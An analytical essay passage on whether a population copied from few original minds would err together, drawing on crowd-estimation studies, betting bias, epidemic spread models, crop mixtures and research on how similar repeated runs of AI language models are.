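Van Dolder and van den Assem's figures allow a rough calculation of how copying would have affected the casino crowds' errors, though they did not study copying themselves. In 2013 the crowd's geometric mean was 10,168 and the true number was 12,564, so μ is ln(10,168 / 12,564), or −0.21, and μ² is 0.045. A first guess had a mean squared error of 3.12, which is the sum of μ², τ² and the variance of the noise. Across all entries, personal bias and noise together had about 1.4 times the variance of personal bias alone, so τ² is about (3.12 − 0.045) / 1.4, or 2.2. It is almost the same in the other two years. The table shows the squared error of a copied population as a multiple of the full crowd's.

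| Randomly chosen originals | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 16 | 7 |
| 2 | 26 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

When the errors are converted back from logarithms, the 2013 crowd was off by a factor of 1.24. A single guess was typically off by a factor of nearly 6, and copies of one random visitor would typically have done only a little better, at 4.5. A population copied from 100 visitors would have been off by a factor of about 1.3.

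Copying one person adds about 2.2 to the squared error in each year, so the ratios differ between years because the human crowds' own errors differed. The added error was large compared with the crowd's own error in 2013, and less so in 2015, when the crowd guessed 86% too high. The number of originals at which copying doubles the squared error is τ²/μ², or about 49 in 2013, 15 in 2014 and 6 in 2015. A population therefore needs the most originals on the questions that human crowds answer best.

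So the claim that a copied population would be barely worse off than humanity is badly wrong for one original and nearly right for a thousand, at least for averages and if someone picks the originals at random. (An exploit that makes every copy of a person fail together is a separate danger.)

Drift would narrow the gap a little. If the copies lived apart until only their lasting similarities remained, the ratio for one original would fall from 50 to about 38 in 2013 and from 7 to about 5 in 2015.

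The ratios are also averages over every visitor who might have been copied. If personal biases follow a bell curve, about one visitor in nine would have produced copies more accurate than the 2013 crowd. In 2015, when the crowd beat only about half of the individual guesses, copies of a random visitor would have had a nearly even chance of beating the crowd. Their error would still have been larger on average, because the worst visitors were so much less accurate than the crowd.

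The formula assumes that every original has equally many copies, which is unlikely. Hanson expects ems to discriminate against less common clans, so popular ones might become much larger. If one original supplied half of the population and 999 others shared the rest equally, a simple average of everyone's judgement would be only as accurate as an average of judgements from four originals. Averaging within each clan and then across clans would solve this problem.

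### When nearly everyone leans the same way

Variety helps much less when the shared bias is large. If people on average guess a bull's weight 100 kg too high and their personal biases are typically only 20 kg, the squared error of a crowd of copies of one person is on average 4% higher than that of the full crowd (10,400 against 10,000). Both crowds guess about 100 kg too high, so the monoculture argument holds in this case, because replacing varied people with copies loses little accuracy.

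Betting on American football comes close to this. Bookmakers set a point spread, the margin by which the favourite (the stronger team) has to win for a bet on it to pay. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and colleagues had fans wager more than $20,000 over a season against spreads that the researchers had altered to favour the weaker team. A wise crowd would have backed the underdogs. The crowd picked favourites 89% of the time, and 83% of the time after a warning that the spreads were too high, according to *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), a University of Chicago summary. The bias grew during the season, although the fans could see their bets losing.

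Real betting shows a similar bias. Columbia Economics Review's *Behavioral Economics in the Age of Sportsbooks* describes the economist Steven Levitt's analysis of about 20,000 bets from the 2004 season. In nearly half of the games, two thirds of the bets were on one side, usually the favourite or the home team, and those bets lost more often than they won. Bookmakers who set spreads to exploit this can make 20 to 30% more profit than if they tried to attract equal money to both sides.

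Pooling can even make a shared bias worse when a group decides by majority vote, which is how many real decisions are made. Suppose each of 100 bettors has a 60% chance of picking the favourite in any game, independently of the others, and the underdog is always the better bet. The majority will pick the favourite in about 97% of games. If all 100 were copies that always made the same choice, they would pick the favourite in only 60% of games, and so would be right far more often than the varied crowd. This can't happen when a group averages its members' estimates, because replacing the members with copies of randomly chosen people never reduces the expected squared error.

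Simmons and colleagues found a remedy. When they asked fans to estimate how many points a team would win by, instead of choosing a side, the crowd's predictions were unbiased. The fans evidently had the knowledge to bet well, but choosing between two teams led them to rely on their feeling about which was stronger. Copies could use this remedy as easily as different people could, because it changes only the question. But someone would first have to notice the bias, and these researchers knew in advance which way the spreads were wrong.

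### When people can see each other's answers

People in real crowds are rarely as independent as the formula assumes, so humanity's advantage over copies may be smaller than the formula implies. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the police had recorded in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, students saw the group's average, everyone's answers or nothing.

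Students who saw other people's answers moved their own guesses closer to those answers. The spread of guesses shrank sharply, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate.

"Undermine" is a strong word for this, because the average did not get worse either. If people's guesses become less varied and the crowd's error stays the same, the typical member must have become more accurate. But the groups lost a warning sign, because an outsider can see from widely scattered guesses that nobody is sure. After the students converged, the truth tended to lie nearer the edge of their range, yet they were more confident than before.

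Copies would give this false reassurance even without seeing each other's answers. In the 2013 casino contest, people's guesses typically differed from the crowd's average by a factor of nearly 6, although that average was close to the truth. By the same rough calculation as before, the guesses of one visitor's copies would typically have differed from their own average by a factor of only about 2.6, but that average would have been wrong by a factor of 4.5. Judging the two groups by how closely their members agreed would therefore have favoured the copies, even though their average was less accurate.

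*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) tested social influence on 1,000 questions, with about 1,700 people and half a million answers. When people saw the crowd's answer so far, the crowd's final answer was slightly worse. It beat 63% of independent individuals on the average numerical question, compared with 66% when people saw no one else's answers. Seeing the three latest answers, or the three most confident ones, made no clear difference.

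The trouble came when the first three people happened to be far off. Those who saw the running answer followed them, and the crowd did not recover. In a population with few originals, the first three answers would more often come from copies of the same person, so they would tend to be wrong in the same direction and a bad start would be harder to recognize.

Social influence can also make a crowd's estimates more accurate. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), a speaker asked an audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and then gave small groups one minute to agree on an answer. Combining the answers of as few as four groups was more accurate than averaging those of thousands of individuals. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues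 reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of influence depends jointly on how centralized the group's network is and how people's first guesses are distributed.

Copies would probably gain less from such debates. People in a group can correct each other partly because they know different things, but four new copies of one person have almost nothing to tell each other.

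### Choosing whom to copy

Nobody would pick the people to be copied at random, and selection can change the shared bias. If all the copies come from an unusual group of people, the shared bias becomes that group's average error instead of humanity's.

Copying one well-chosen person could be an improvement on averaging many people's judgements. *When is a crowd wise?* shows that a simple average doesn't always beat the judgement of someone who wasn't chosen at random. But the benefit of copying depends on whether anyone is reliably good at the task. Simoiu and colleagues found that some people were consistently better than the crowd at estimating the populations of countries. When people estimated the retail prices of products, those who did well on one question often did badly on the next, so hardly anyone beat the crowd over 20 questions. An employer could therefore find someone worth copying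 to estimate populations, but would have trouble finding anyone to estimate prices.

Hanson expects employers to select for productivity. He describes typical ems as about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists, and as tending to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted, married and religious. Nobody knows which errors such people share. They would probably do better than average on some questions and worse on others, since cognitive skill had mixed effects in Stango and Zinman's survey.

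Even a weak link between productivity and a bias could matter, because choosing the top thousand of 8 billion people would select only one in 8 million. If productivity follows a bell curve, the top thousand are on average about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose productivity has a correlation of 0.1 with people's personal bias about the weight of bulls, and this bias has a standard deviation of 40 kg. The thousand's guesses would then be, on average, about 21 kg (0.1 × 5.3 × 40) further in one direction than everyone else's.

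If humanity's shared bias is 30 kg too high, theirs would be 51 kg or 9 kg, depending on which way productive people lean. Their squared error would be nearly three times humanity's in the first case and less than a tenth of it in the second. Having a thousand originals would make almost no difference to this, since their personal biases would no longer average out to zero. (A link found among ordinary people might not hold at such extremes, so these figures only illustrate how sensitive the result is.)

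The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Hanson is wrong about which people would be copied. In his review for Econlib, he asks why employers would not mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics who serve without complaint. According to *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, Caplan said that the whole analysis depends on who gets copied, and that no standard academic theory covers this. Hanson reports in *Caplan Debate Status* that Caplan went on to argue that ems copied from such workaholics would never disagree with each other.

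Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that ems might be somewhat more submissive than today's workers but would still be recognizably human. He thinks the few hundred most productive people alive today are the best guide to what ems would be like, and that jobs that require creativity, initiative or persuasion don't reward total obedience. This is a good argument against the extreme version of Caplan's view, because an employee who never disagrees can't warn an employer about a mistake. It is less convincing for routine work, and Caplan is right that the choice of whom to copy matters more than almost anything else in the scenario.

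Moderate docility could cancel much of the benefit of having many originals. Suppose a thousand varied originals each form their own opinion but then give 80% of the weight to their employer's. Most of each original's error would then come from the employer's personal bias, which averaging can't remove because they all share it. The average of their judgements would be about as accurate as the average from 1.6 randomly chosen originals who didn't defer to the employer (1 / 0.8²). If they gave the employer's opinion a weight of 50%, the equivalent number would still be only four. Different employers would err in different ways, so the economy as a whole would be more varied than any single firm.

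People who resist influence help a crowd for the same reason. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that when members of a biased crowd learn each other's answers, they tend to cluster more tightly around a wrong answer. It proposes improving the estimate by accounting for how individuals differ. A population selected for docility might have too few stubborn members for this to work. But obeying an employer differs from following one's peers, and agreeable people were not clearly more likely to conform in Franzen and Mader's experiment on group pressure.

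Employers could also test candidates before copying them on a large scale. In a later piece for Econlib, Caplan suggests making a few dozen copies of someone and seeing what they accomplish under pressure. The same method could measure each candidate's biases, and an employer could then pair someone who guesses 20 kg too high with someone who guesses 20 kg too low. This would work only if the biases stayed the same from one question to the next, and the casino crowd's biases changed between questions.

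## Total failure, spread and deliberate attack

Two populations can lose the same average share of their members to exploits, even though one loses a steady fraction every time and the other loses either everybody or nobody. The main reason to fear a monoculture is that it could lose everybody at once, and this risk can't be seen from the average alone.

### The same average, different worst cases

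Suppose an exploit works on 30% of the people who might be copied. For simplicity, assume that copies of one person either all fall for it or all resist it, although in practice momentary noise and different experiences after copying would make some copies respond differently. If the exploit reaches all of humanity, about 30% of people fall for it every time. If it reaches a population copied from one randomly chosen person, there is a 30% chance that everyone falls for it and a 70% chance that nobody does. On average, 30% fall for it in both cases.

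With ten originals and the same number of copies of each, the exploit works on more than half of the population if it works on at least six of the ten originals. The probability of this is about 4.7%. The last column of the table shows the results if the exploit works on 70% of people instead.

| Population | Chance that more than half fall (30% exploit) | Chance that everyone falls (30% exploit) | Chance that more than half fall (70% exploit) |
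|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of 1 original | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Copies of 10 originals | 4.7% | 1 in 170,000 | 85% |
| Copies of 100 originals | About 1 in 100,000 | Practically zero | Almost 100% |
| Varied humans | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically 100% |

The comparison reverses for the exploit that works on 70% of people, as it did for the football bettors under majority voting. The exploit always defeats a majority of varied humanity, while copies of one original have a 30% chance of escaping it completely. Copying therefore protects majority decisions from some mistakes that most people make, but exposes them to mistakes that only a minority make. The 27-country study of financial decisions found some biases that most people had and others that only a minority had.

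Whether variety helps also depends on how many people must fail before something goes badly wrong. Imagine that ten guards each have a key to the same vault, and a thief tries the 30% exploit on all of them. If any one key opens the vault, the thief has a 97% chance of getting in against ten varied guards, compared with 30% against ten copies. If the vault opens only with all ten keys, the thief succeeds against the varied guards about once in 170,000 attempts, but still succeeds against the copies 30% of the time. Variety therefore protects people when harm requires many of them to fail together, but it can make things worse when one or a few failures are enough, as when a radio station needs to persuade only a few local leaders.

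### Trying again

An attacker whose first exploit fails can try another. Suppose they have ten, each of which works on 30% of people, and resistance to one is independent of resistance to the others. There is a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) that at least one will work on copies of one original. On average, the attacker needs three or four attempts.

Among ordinary people, 97% would also fall for at least one of the ten attempts, but they would fall for different ones, and no single attempt would fool many more than 30% of the population. If the population were copied from ten originals, there would be about a 38% chance that at least one of the ten attempts would fool more than half of it. With 100 originals, the chance would be about one in 10,000.

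This protection is weaker if the attacker can use several exploits at once. Two unrelated exploits of this kind would affect 51% of humanity between them, and thirteen would affect 99%. The attacker still needs more working exploits against a varied population than against copies of a single original, where one is enough.

Biologists have considered the same problem in insect colonies. *The costs and benefits of genetic heterogeneity in resistance against parasites* (2006) points out that a genetically varied colony must be vulnerable to more kinds of parasite than a uniform one. Each infection may do less damage, but the colony may catch more infections, so the benefit of variety could be smaller than people think.

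Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, assumes that each type of parasite infects only certain genetic types of host. On that assumption, when uniform groups of animals face one type of parasite, some groups should suffer badly and others hardly at all. When they face many types, almost every uniform group should suffer, because at least one type can infect it. The same thing happens to copies of one original when the number of exploits they face rises from one to ten.

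The evidence for this is suggestive but patchy. Bensch, O'Connor and Cornwallis (2021), in *Living with relatives offsets the harm caused by pathogens in natural populations*, compared groups of close relatives with groups of less related individuals. In experiments that exposed the groups to pathogens, death rates varied about 2.4 times as much between groups of relatives as between the other groups, after allowing for differences in the average. Observational studies found no such difference. Only one experiment in their data, on water fleas, used several pathogens. The clonal groups varied more than the mixed ones, but the difference shrank as the number of pathogens rose.

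Paplauskas found a less consistent pattern in 211 comparisons from 48 studies of animals and bacteria. Genetic variety among hosts modestly reduced parasites' average success but had no clear overall effect on how much that success varied. It roughly halved the variation among hosts that reproduce asexually, the hosts most like copied minds. The effect of having many types of parasite is hard to judge, because nearly all the studies with few types took place in laboratories and most of those with many in the field.

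### How an exploit spreads

All these exploits reach everyone directly, as a broadcast does. A rumour, or a swindle whose victims recruit their friends, spreads from person to person. People who don't fall for it then protect others as well as themselves, because they don't pass it on.

Epidemiologists use a simple rule to work out whether something will spread. Ashby and Best (2021), in *Herd immunity*, give a version that allows for precautions such as social distancing. Without precautions, and if people mix at random, it becomes

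R = R₀ × S

R is the number of new cases each case produces. R₀ is the number each case would produce if everyone were susceptible, and S is the share of people who are susceptible. An outbreak grows only if R is greater than 1.

Suppose everyone who falls for a swindle pitches it to an average of 2.5 others. If it works on 30% of people, each victim recruits an average of 0.75 more (2.5 × 0.3). A hundred victims recruit 75 more, who recruit about 56, and the swindle dies out after about 400 victims. In a population copied from one susceptible original, each victim recruits 2.5 more, so a hundred victims recruit 250, who recruit 625. Growth slows only when victims start running out of new people to pitch.

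A standard equation gives the share of people, z, whom an outbreak has reached by the time it ends. When everyone is susceptible at the start, it is

z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

With an R₀ of 2.5, z is 89%. The other 11% of the copies escape only because, by chance, no one tries the swindle on them.

The two populations no longer have the same average loss. Copies of a random original have a 30% chance of losing 89% of their population, an average loss of 27%, while varied humanity loses a few hundred people. When an exploit has to spread, variety can therefore reduce the average damage as well as the worst case. But this benefit depends on R staying below 1. If every victim made a convincing pitch to ten people, R would be 3 even among varied humans, and the swindle would reach about 28% of them, close to the average loss of 30% for copies.

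In the original example, the swindle grows only if more than 40% of people are susceptible (1 / 2.5). With copies of different people mixing freely, a population copied from ten originals would pass that threshold if the swindle worked on at least five of the originals, which has a 15% probability.

The rule is only a rough guide, because people differ in how many others they meet. For a disease with the same R₀ of 2.5, the rule implies that 60% of people must be immune before the disease declines. *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity* puts the figure at about 43% if people become immune by catching the disease, because those with the most contacts tend to catch it first. The 43% is meant as an illustration, not a best estimate. Similarly, a sceptic who meets many people, such as a teacher or shopkeeper, would do more to stop a swindle spreading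 than one who meets few.

### When like-minded people cluster

People also often choose the company of others who think as they do. Suppose the swindle still works on only 30% of the population, but 60% of a susceptible person's contacts are susceptible too. Each victim now produces 1.5 new ones (2.5 × 0.6), so the swindle grows instead of dying out. It eventually reaches about 58% of the people it can work on, or 17% of everyone. Fine, Eames and Heymann describe the same danger for vaccination in *Herd Immunity*. A group that mostly refuses vaccines and mixes mainly with its own members remains vulnerable, no matter how many people outside it are immune.

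For nearly 30 years, more than 98% of Dutch children had received a first dose of measles vaccine by age two, well above the roughly 95% that should prevent large outbreaks. Yet outbreaks in 1999–2000 and 2013–14 each infected some 30,000 people. Munday, Atkins and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the risk and spatial spread of measles*, explain these outbreaks by mapping how siblings link the country's schools. Unvaccinated children were concentrated in Orthodox Protestant and Anthroposophic schools, and families who chose such a primary school often chose a similar secondary school. Simulations that included both these links and the differences in vaccination between schools matched the location of cases in the 2013 outbreak far better than simulations that left out either one.

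If copies of the same person lived and worked together as a clan, nearly all of a susceptible copy's contacts would also be susceptible. With few resistant neighbours to block it, the swindle could spread through that clan even if it failed on every other clan. Clustering would, however, make it harder for the swindle to pass from one susceptible clan to another.

False beliefs may depend even more on clustering than diseases do. One infected person can pass on measles, but someone may believe a strange story only after hearing it from several people. If a person has to hear it from two particular friends, and 30% of people are susceptible to it, there is a 9% chance that both friends are susceptible. That rises to 36% if each friend has a 60% chance of being susceptible, and to 100% if both are copies of a susceptible original.

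In a simulation by Törnberg (*Echo chambers and viral misinformation*, 2018), a tight cluster of like-minded people helped this kind of story spread through the rest of a network, probably because the cluster provided its first supporters. *Rumor Propagation is Amplified by Echo Chambers in Social Media* (Choi, Chun and colleagues, 2020) examined 125 real rumours that some 176,000 Twitter users had passed on. Rumours tended to travel further and faster when members of echo chambers spread them. However, the researchers defined an echo chamber as a group of users who had spread the same rumours, so this may partly show that people who often spread rumours are good at it.

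### Mixed crops

Farmers in Yunnan, China, tested the value of variety on a large scale. They grow a glutinous rice that sells for a high price but is very susceptible to rice blast, a fungal disease. In a trial published in *Nature* in 2000, Zhu Youyong and other scientists planted it among rows of a resistant hybrid. According to Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, whose scientists took part, mixing the two reduced the severity of blast by 94% and raised the glutinous rice's yield by 89%. ECHOcommunity reports that farmers had stopped using fungicides by the end of the two-year trial, although not every combination of varieties that the researchers identified controlled the disease.

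These figures overstate how much the neighbours' resistance helped. The glutinous plants were 35 to 40 cm taller than the hybrids, so in a mixed field they stood in drier air. *Panicle blast and canopy moisture in rice cultivar mixtures* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2005) reports that the air around the glutinous rice was saturated on 20 mornings when it grew alone and on about two when it grew in a mixture. Dew covered 84% of its leaf area when it grew alone and 36% in a mixture. The fungus does better on wet leaves, so the drier air probably accounts for much of the benefit, and it has no obvious equivalent in minds.

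Another possible explanation applies better to minds. *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* suggests that part of the benefit arose because the two kinds of rice belong to different subspecies. Strains of the fungus adapted to one did poorly on the other. Similarly, the computer program that learned to steer people's choices had little success with a different kind of learner.

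Most trials of genetic variety have shown smaller effects. Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, combined 102 studies. Genetic variety reduced disease and parasites by about 50% in crop experiments and about 20% in experiments on other organisms. They found no consistent relationship between genetic variety and disease or parasites in wild populations.

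The wild populations don't necessarily show that variety is useless in nature. Gibson and Nguyen explain that parasites can create variety, because they spread most easily among the most common types of host and so give rare types an advantage. Populations with many parasites could therefore become more varied, which would hide any protection the variety gave.

Variety may help crops more because crop breeders often rely on a single gene for resistance. Researchers also know which varieties resist a disease, so they can choose a mixture whose varieties differ in resistance. Japanese breeders produced a set of lines of Koshihikari, a popular rice, that were nearly identical except in their resistance to blast, a fungal disease. Farmers grew the mixture on 94,000 hectares in 2005. *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022)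 describes how the mixture's managers changed the proportions of the lines as new types of the fungus appeared.

American corn in 1970 varied in many ways, but not in the trait that made it vulnerable to blight. A thousand original minds with different talents and tastes could likewise give little protection if they all had the same weakness, while a handful that differed in that weakness could give a good deal.

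Being alike can also have advantages. Bensch and colleagues found that, in species that normally live with their kin, groups of close relatives died at lower rates when there were no pathogens, presumably because relatives help each other. Copied minds might also find it easy to trust and understand each other, so they could do better than varied people in a world with few exploits.

Exploits also differ from disease because a swindler can study the victims, while a fungus evolves without a plan. Resistance to a disease may come from one gene, but resistance to an exploit often seems to depend on experience and several different traits. People who escape a swindle can also warn others about it, unlike rice plants that escape blast.

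### What holdouts do for everyone else

People who resist an exploit can help those who don't. Even an exploit that works on 95% of people would fail on 400 million of the world's 8 billion. A random group of 20 people has a 64% chance of including at least one person who resists, and a group of 100 almost certainly includes one. But in a population copied from one susceptible original, copies would resist only by luck or because of something they had experienced since copying.

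A holdout can alert a group to its mistake. If nine accountants accept a forged invoice and the tenth objects, the other nine have a reason to look again. Ten copies of one accountant who all accept it have no such prompt. They may not notice a problem until the money runs out, and even then they may blame something else, as the Azande did when their oracle failed.

Holdouts can also warn others. *Containing misinformation* presents a theoretical model of how false stories spread when individual users correct the ones they come across. In the spread rule, a warning that reaches people before the swindle does makes some of them immune and so reduces S. But warnings work only on people who trust the source, and a lone objector among believers may give in or keep quiet.

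Someone also has to keep things running and repair the damage. If 30% of every profession falls for an exploit, hospitals and power stations will struggle, but most of their staff will still do their jobs properly. Even if most of a copied population resisted, it might lose most of one profession, because copies of the same mind might do the same job. In the essay *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, the writer Gwern imagines a humanity that reproduces by cloning and predicts that each clan would gradually specialize in the occupations that suited it best.

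Suppose ten clans each run one essential service, such as electricity or medicine, and the exploit has a 30% chance of working on each clan. There is a 97% chance that it works on at least one of them and a whole service fails at once. There is only a 4.7% chance that it affects more than half of the population, but losing all the electricians could be a disaster even if everyone else was fine.

### Rehearsing on a private copy

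All of these probabilities assume that the attacker doesn't know in advance whether an exploit will work. But someone who holds a copy of the original can test exploits on it in private, restoring it to its earlier state after each failure so that it doesn't remember the attempt. The attacker targets the rest of the population only after finding an exploit that works, and until then the others have no warning.

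Computer criminals already practise on their own machines, confident that the results will be the same on their victims' machines, as Business Insider's *Computer Security* explains. A column in Communications of the ACM points out that identical copies of a program all contain the same flaws, so an attack on one will work on all of them. The column contrasts these copies with versions that do the same job using different code. Even if those versions all contained the same flaw, an attacker would probably still need a different attack for each. Humans who share a bias but differ in its strength and triggers are more like those versions.

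Rehearsal takes away the one clear advantage that copies of a single original had. A random exploit with a 30% chance of working fails against all of them 70% of the time, but an attacker who has rehearsed doesn't use the exploits they would resist. Rehearsal also makes very poor ideas useful. If only one idea in 10,000 works, an attacker who tries 50,000 in private has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that works. An attacker who tried them in public would fail thousands of times first, and somebody would surely notice.

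Nobody can rehearse against humanity in this way. Advertisers and swindlers test their messages on small groups, but they can't reset the people they test. If a message works on 30% of a test group, they can expect it to work on about 30% of everyone else, whereas an attacker whose exploit works reliably on one copy can expect it to work on nearly all the others.

A rehearsal on a stolen copy would predict the real result less well the further the copies had drifted apart. An exploit that relied on a detail of the original's childhood would probably still work after years, but one that relied on a passing mood might fail within hours. A copy on a thief's computer might also behave differently from one in an office with colleagues to advise it. The attacker could allow for some of these differences by rehearsing in many settings. If the population came from several originals, a stolen copy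 of one would show the attacker how to mislead only that person's copies.

### Whether copies could learn from each other's mistakes

The best reply to the fear of total failure is that copies can study themselves too. Gwern's essay argues that clones would know their own weaknesses far better than ordinary people know theirs. If members of a clan tended to develop coeliac disease, in which gluten damages the gut, the clan would watch for it from birth and its cooks would not use gluten. Older members would similarly teach younger ones how to cope with the clan's psychological weaknesses. Teachers who had already taught thousands of almost identical pupils would know what each new class was likely to misunderstand.

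Experiments would also be more informative. When people differ, researchers need large samples to separate a treatment's effect from differences between patients. The essay estimates that, with the same number of subjects, a clan could run 10 to 100 times as many experiments of equal quality as an organization testing random people. But the results, such as a cure for cancer, might not apply to anyone outside the clan.

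The argument should apply even more strongly to digital copies. Unlike clones, they would start with the same memories, so what happened to one would be better evidence of what could happen to the others. People who hear that a stranger has lost money to a swindle can tell themselves they would never have fallen for it, but a copy would have much less reason to think this about a swindle that fooled another copy.

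But learning takes time, and it helps only if some copies fail before the others. Suppose a trap catches one copy in a million each day, and a clan of a billion needs a week to recognize the pattern and warn everyone. The clan loses 7,000 members and the rest are safe. If the same trap reaches every copy on the same morning, no copies are left to learn from it, so an attacker who has rehearsed has good reason to strike them all at once.

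The clan also has to recognize that it has failed. An illness causes symptoms, and clan members who eat differently can compare their health. A bias that leads every copy to the same wrong conclusion may cause no symptoms and no disagreement, so the clan could go on teaching that conclusion to the young as wisdom. Outsiders might notice the mistake, but according to the essay, clans would guard their knowledge as trade secrets, which would make it harder to check. A clan's records of its own weaknesses would also be very useful to an attacker.

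In the blog post *Help Me Imagine*, Hanson imagines many copies of the same group of people. Some might not want to hear anything about their other selves, while others might want to know how many copies of their marriage had lasted and what the couples had argued about. He suggests that groups might deliberately keep their lives similar. That would let them learn more from one another, but it would also remove the differences in experience that might have left some as holdouts.

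## What identical AI models show

Widely used AI language models are the only large population of copied minds that researchers can test now. Every conversation with a given version of a model starts from the same set of numbers, which its makers fixed in training, so a thousand conversations are a thousand runs of the same mind. Anyone can check how these copies behave, which nobody can yet do for copies of a person.

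Runs of a model differ from copied people in several ways. A model learns from the writing of millions of people, so its runs could in principle be as varied as those authors. Companies then train it further to give the kind of answers they want, a step with no close equivalent in copying a brain. A run usually passes no memories to the next, so runs resemble new copies rather than copies that have lived apart. Their moment-to-moment variation comes mostly from randomness in how the model picks each word, which a setting called temperature controls.

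### Repeated runs of one model

In an early test, reported in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the questions from 14 Many Labs 2 studies, about 1,000 times each. They could not analyse six of the 14 because nearly every run gave the same answer to a central question. These questions had no right answer. One asked whether the respondent would rather kiss a favourite film star or receive $50.

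Changing the order of the options could also change the answer in nearly all runs. When the researchers asked about politics, 99.6% of runs chose a conservative label, but when they reversed the options, 99.3% chose a liberal one. Someone could exploit this to change the answer in almost every run, although most of the other uniform answers stayed the same when the order changed.

Another study found that people tend to think a giver more generous if the gift is expensive for its kind, even if it costs less than a gift that is cheap for its kind. In Many Labs 2, this bias shifted people's ratings by 0.78 standard deviations, so ratings of the two gifts overlapped a good deal. GPT-3.5 had the same bias, but its ratings shifted by 9.25 standard deviations. Because a rating scale has ends, a shift that large is possible only if the ratings hardly vary between runs, so practically every run showed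 the bias.

Models newer than GPT-3.5 also vary less than people, though by very different amounts. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 258 experiments, mostly about common-sense reasoning. Repeated runs of GPT-5.2 varied 72% as much as people did, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus.

Raising the temperature may not vary a model's answers much. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports that one model's answers stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. This is because a model that strongly prefers one answer still usually picks it at a higher temperature. If a model picks one of two answers 99.9% of the time at a temperature of 1, the odds are 999 to 1. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of those odds, which reduces them to about 32 to 1, so the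 model still picks the same answer 97% of the time.

Copied people would probably vary less than humanity too, because new copies of one person would differ only through momentary noise. If 63% of the variance in proneness to anchoring is lasting, as the retest figure suggests, and the other 37% is noise, copies of one person would have about 61% of the human standard deviation (√0.37). If Wu and colleagues' measure behaves like a standard deviation, GPT-5.2 varies about as much as copied people might, and Claude Opus much less. The comparison is loose because the tasks are different.

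Telling a model to imagine many different people restores only some of the variety. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) examined models' predictions of how particular people would answer survey questions. In one large dataset, the predictions typically had about half the spread of the real answers.

### Whether the runs make the same errors

Uniform answers do no harm if they are right, but averaging runs helps only if their errors differ. Fortuna and Bertalanič had 15 fairly small open-weight models (which anyone can download) estimate 529 quantities, about 350 times each. The errors of two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 runs are about as informative as 1.1 independent estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers from different models are about as informative as 1.65 independent estimates. In practice, averaging 30 runs of one model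 typically reduced the error by only 1.7%.

These figures allow a rough comparison with the visitors to the Dutch casinos. The bias all the models share accounts for 0.591 of the variance in their errors. Each model's own bias accounts for another 0.315 (0.906 − 0.591), and noise for the remaining 0.094. On a single question, unlimited runs of one model are about as accurate as one run each from 1.3 different models (0.409 / 0.315). For the casino visitors, unlimited guesses from one person were about as accurate as one guess each from 1.5 people. So asking a model again helps even less than asking a person again, perhaps partly because the researchers used a low temperature.

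Discussion did not help much either. Over two rounds, runs received each other's answers and revised their own. This removed 93% of the disagreement within a group but hardly changed the error that the runs shared.

### Open-ended requests

Many requests have no correct answer, so researchers measure how similar the models' answers are to each other. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, 50 times each. They scored the similarity of each pair of answers with a program that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. A model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and answers from different models to the same request averaged 0.71 to 0.82.

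Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request will look alike even if their ideas differ. They found that 20 to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study passed that score two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. But the original study did not ask people to answer the same requests, so nobody knows how much more varied people's answers would have been.

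Counting ideas avoids some of these problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 mostly newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. People might also think of a river first, and time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 subjects tested. Changing the instructions made answers more varied.

Copies of a model can differ more when they choose at random from a list of answers. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) describes a game that rewarded players for giving different answers. Two runs of the same model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 9% for two randomly chosen models. When the researchers told models to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, the figures fell to 12% and 4%. But varied answers do not guarantee varied errors. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, giving each run different instructions did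 not reliably make the group more accurate.

### Consulting different models

Someone who distrusts a single model can ask several, much as an employer could copy several people instead of one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 of the models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On a harder set, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

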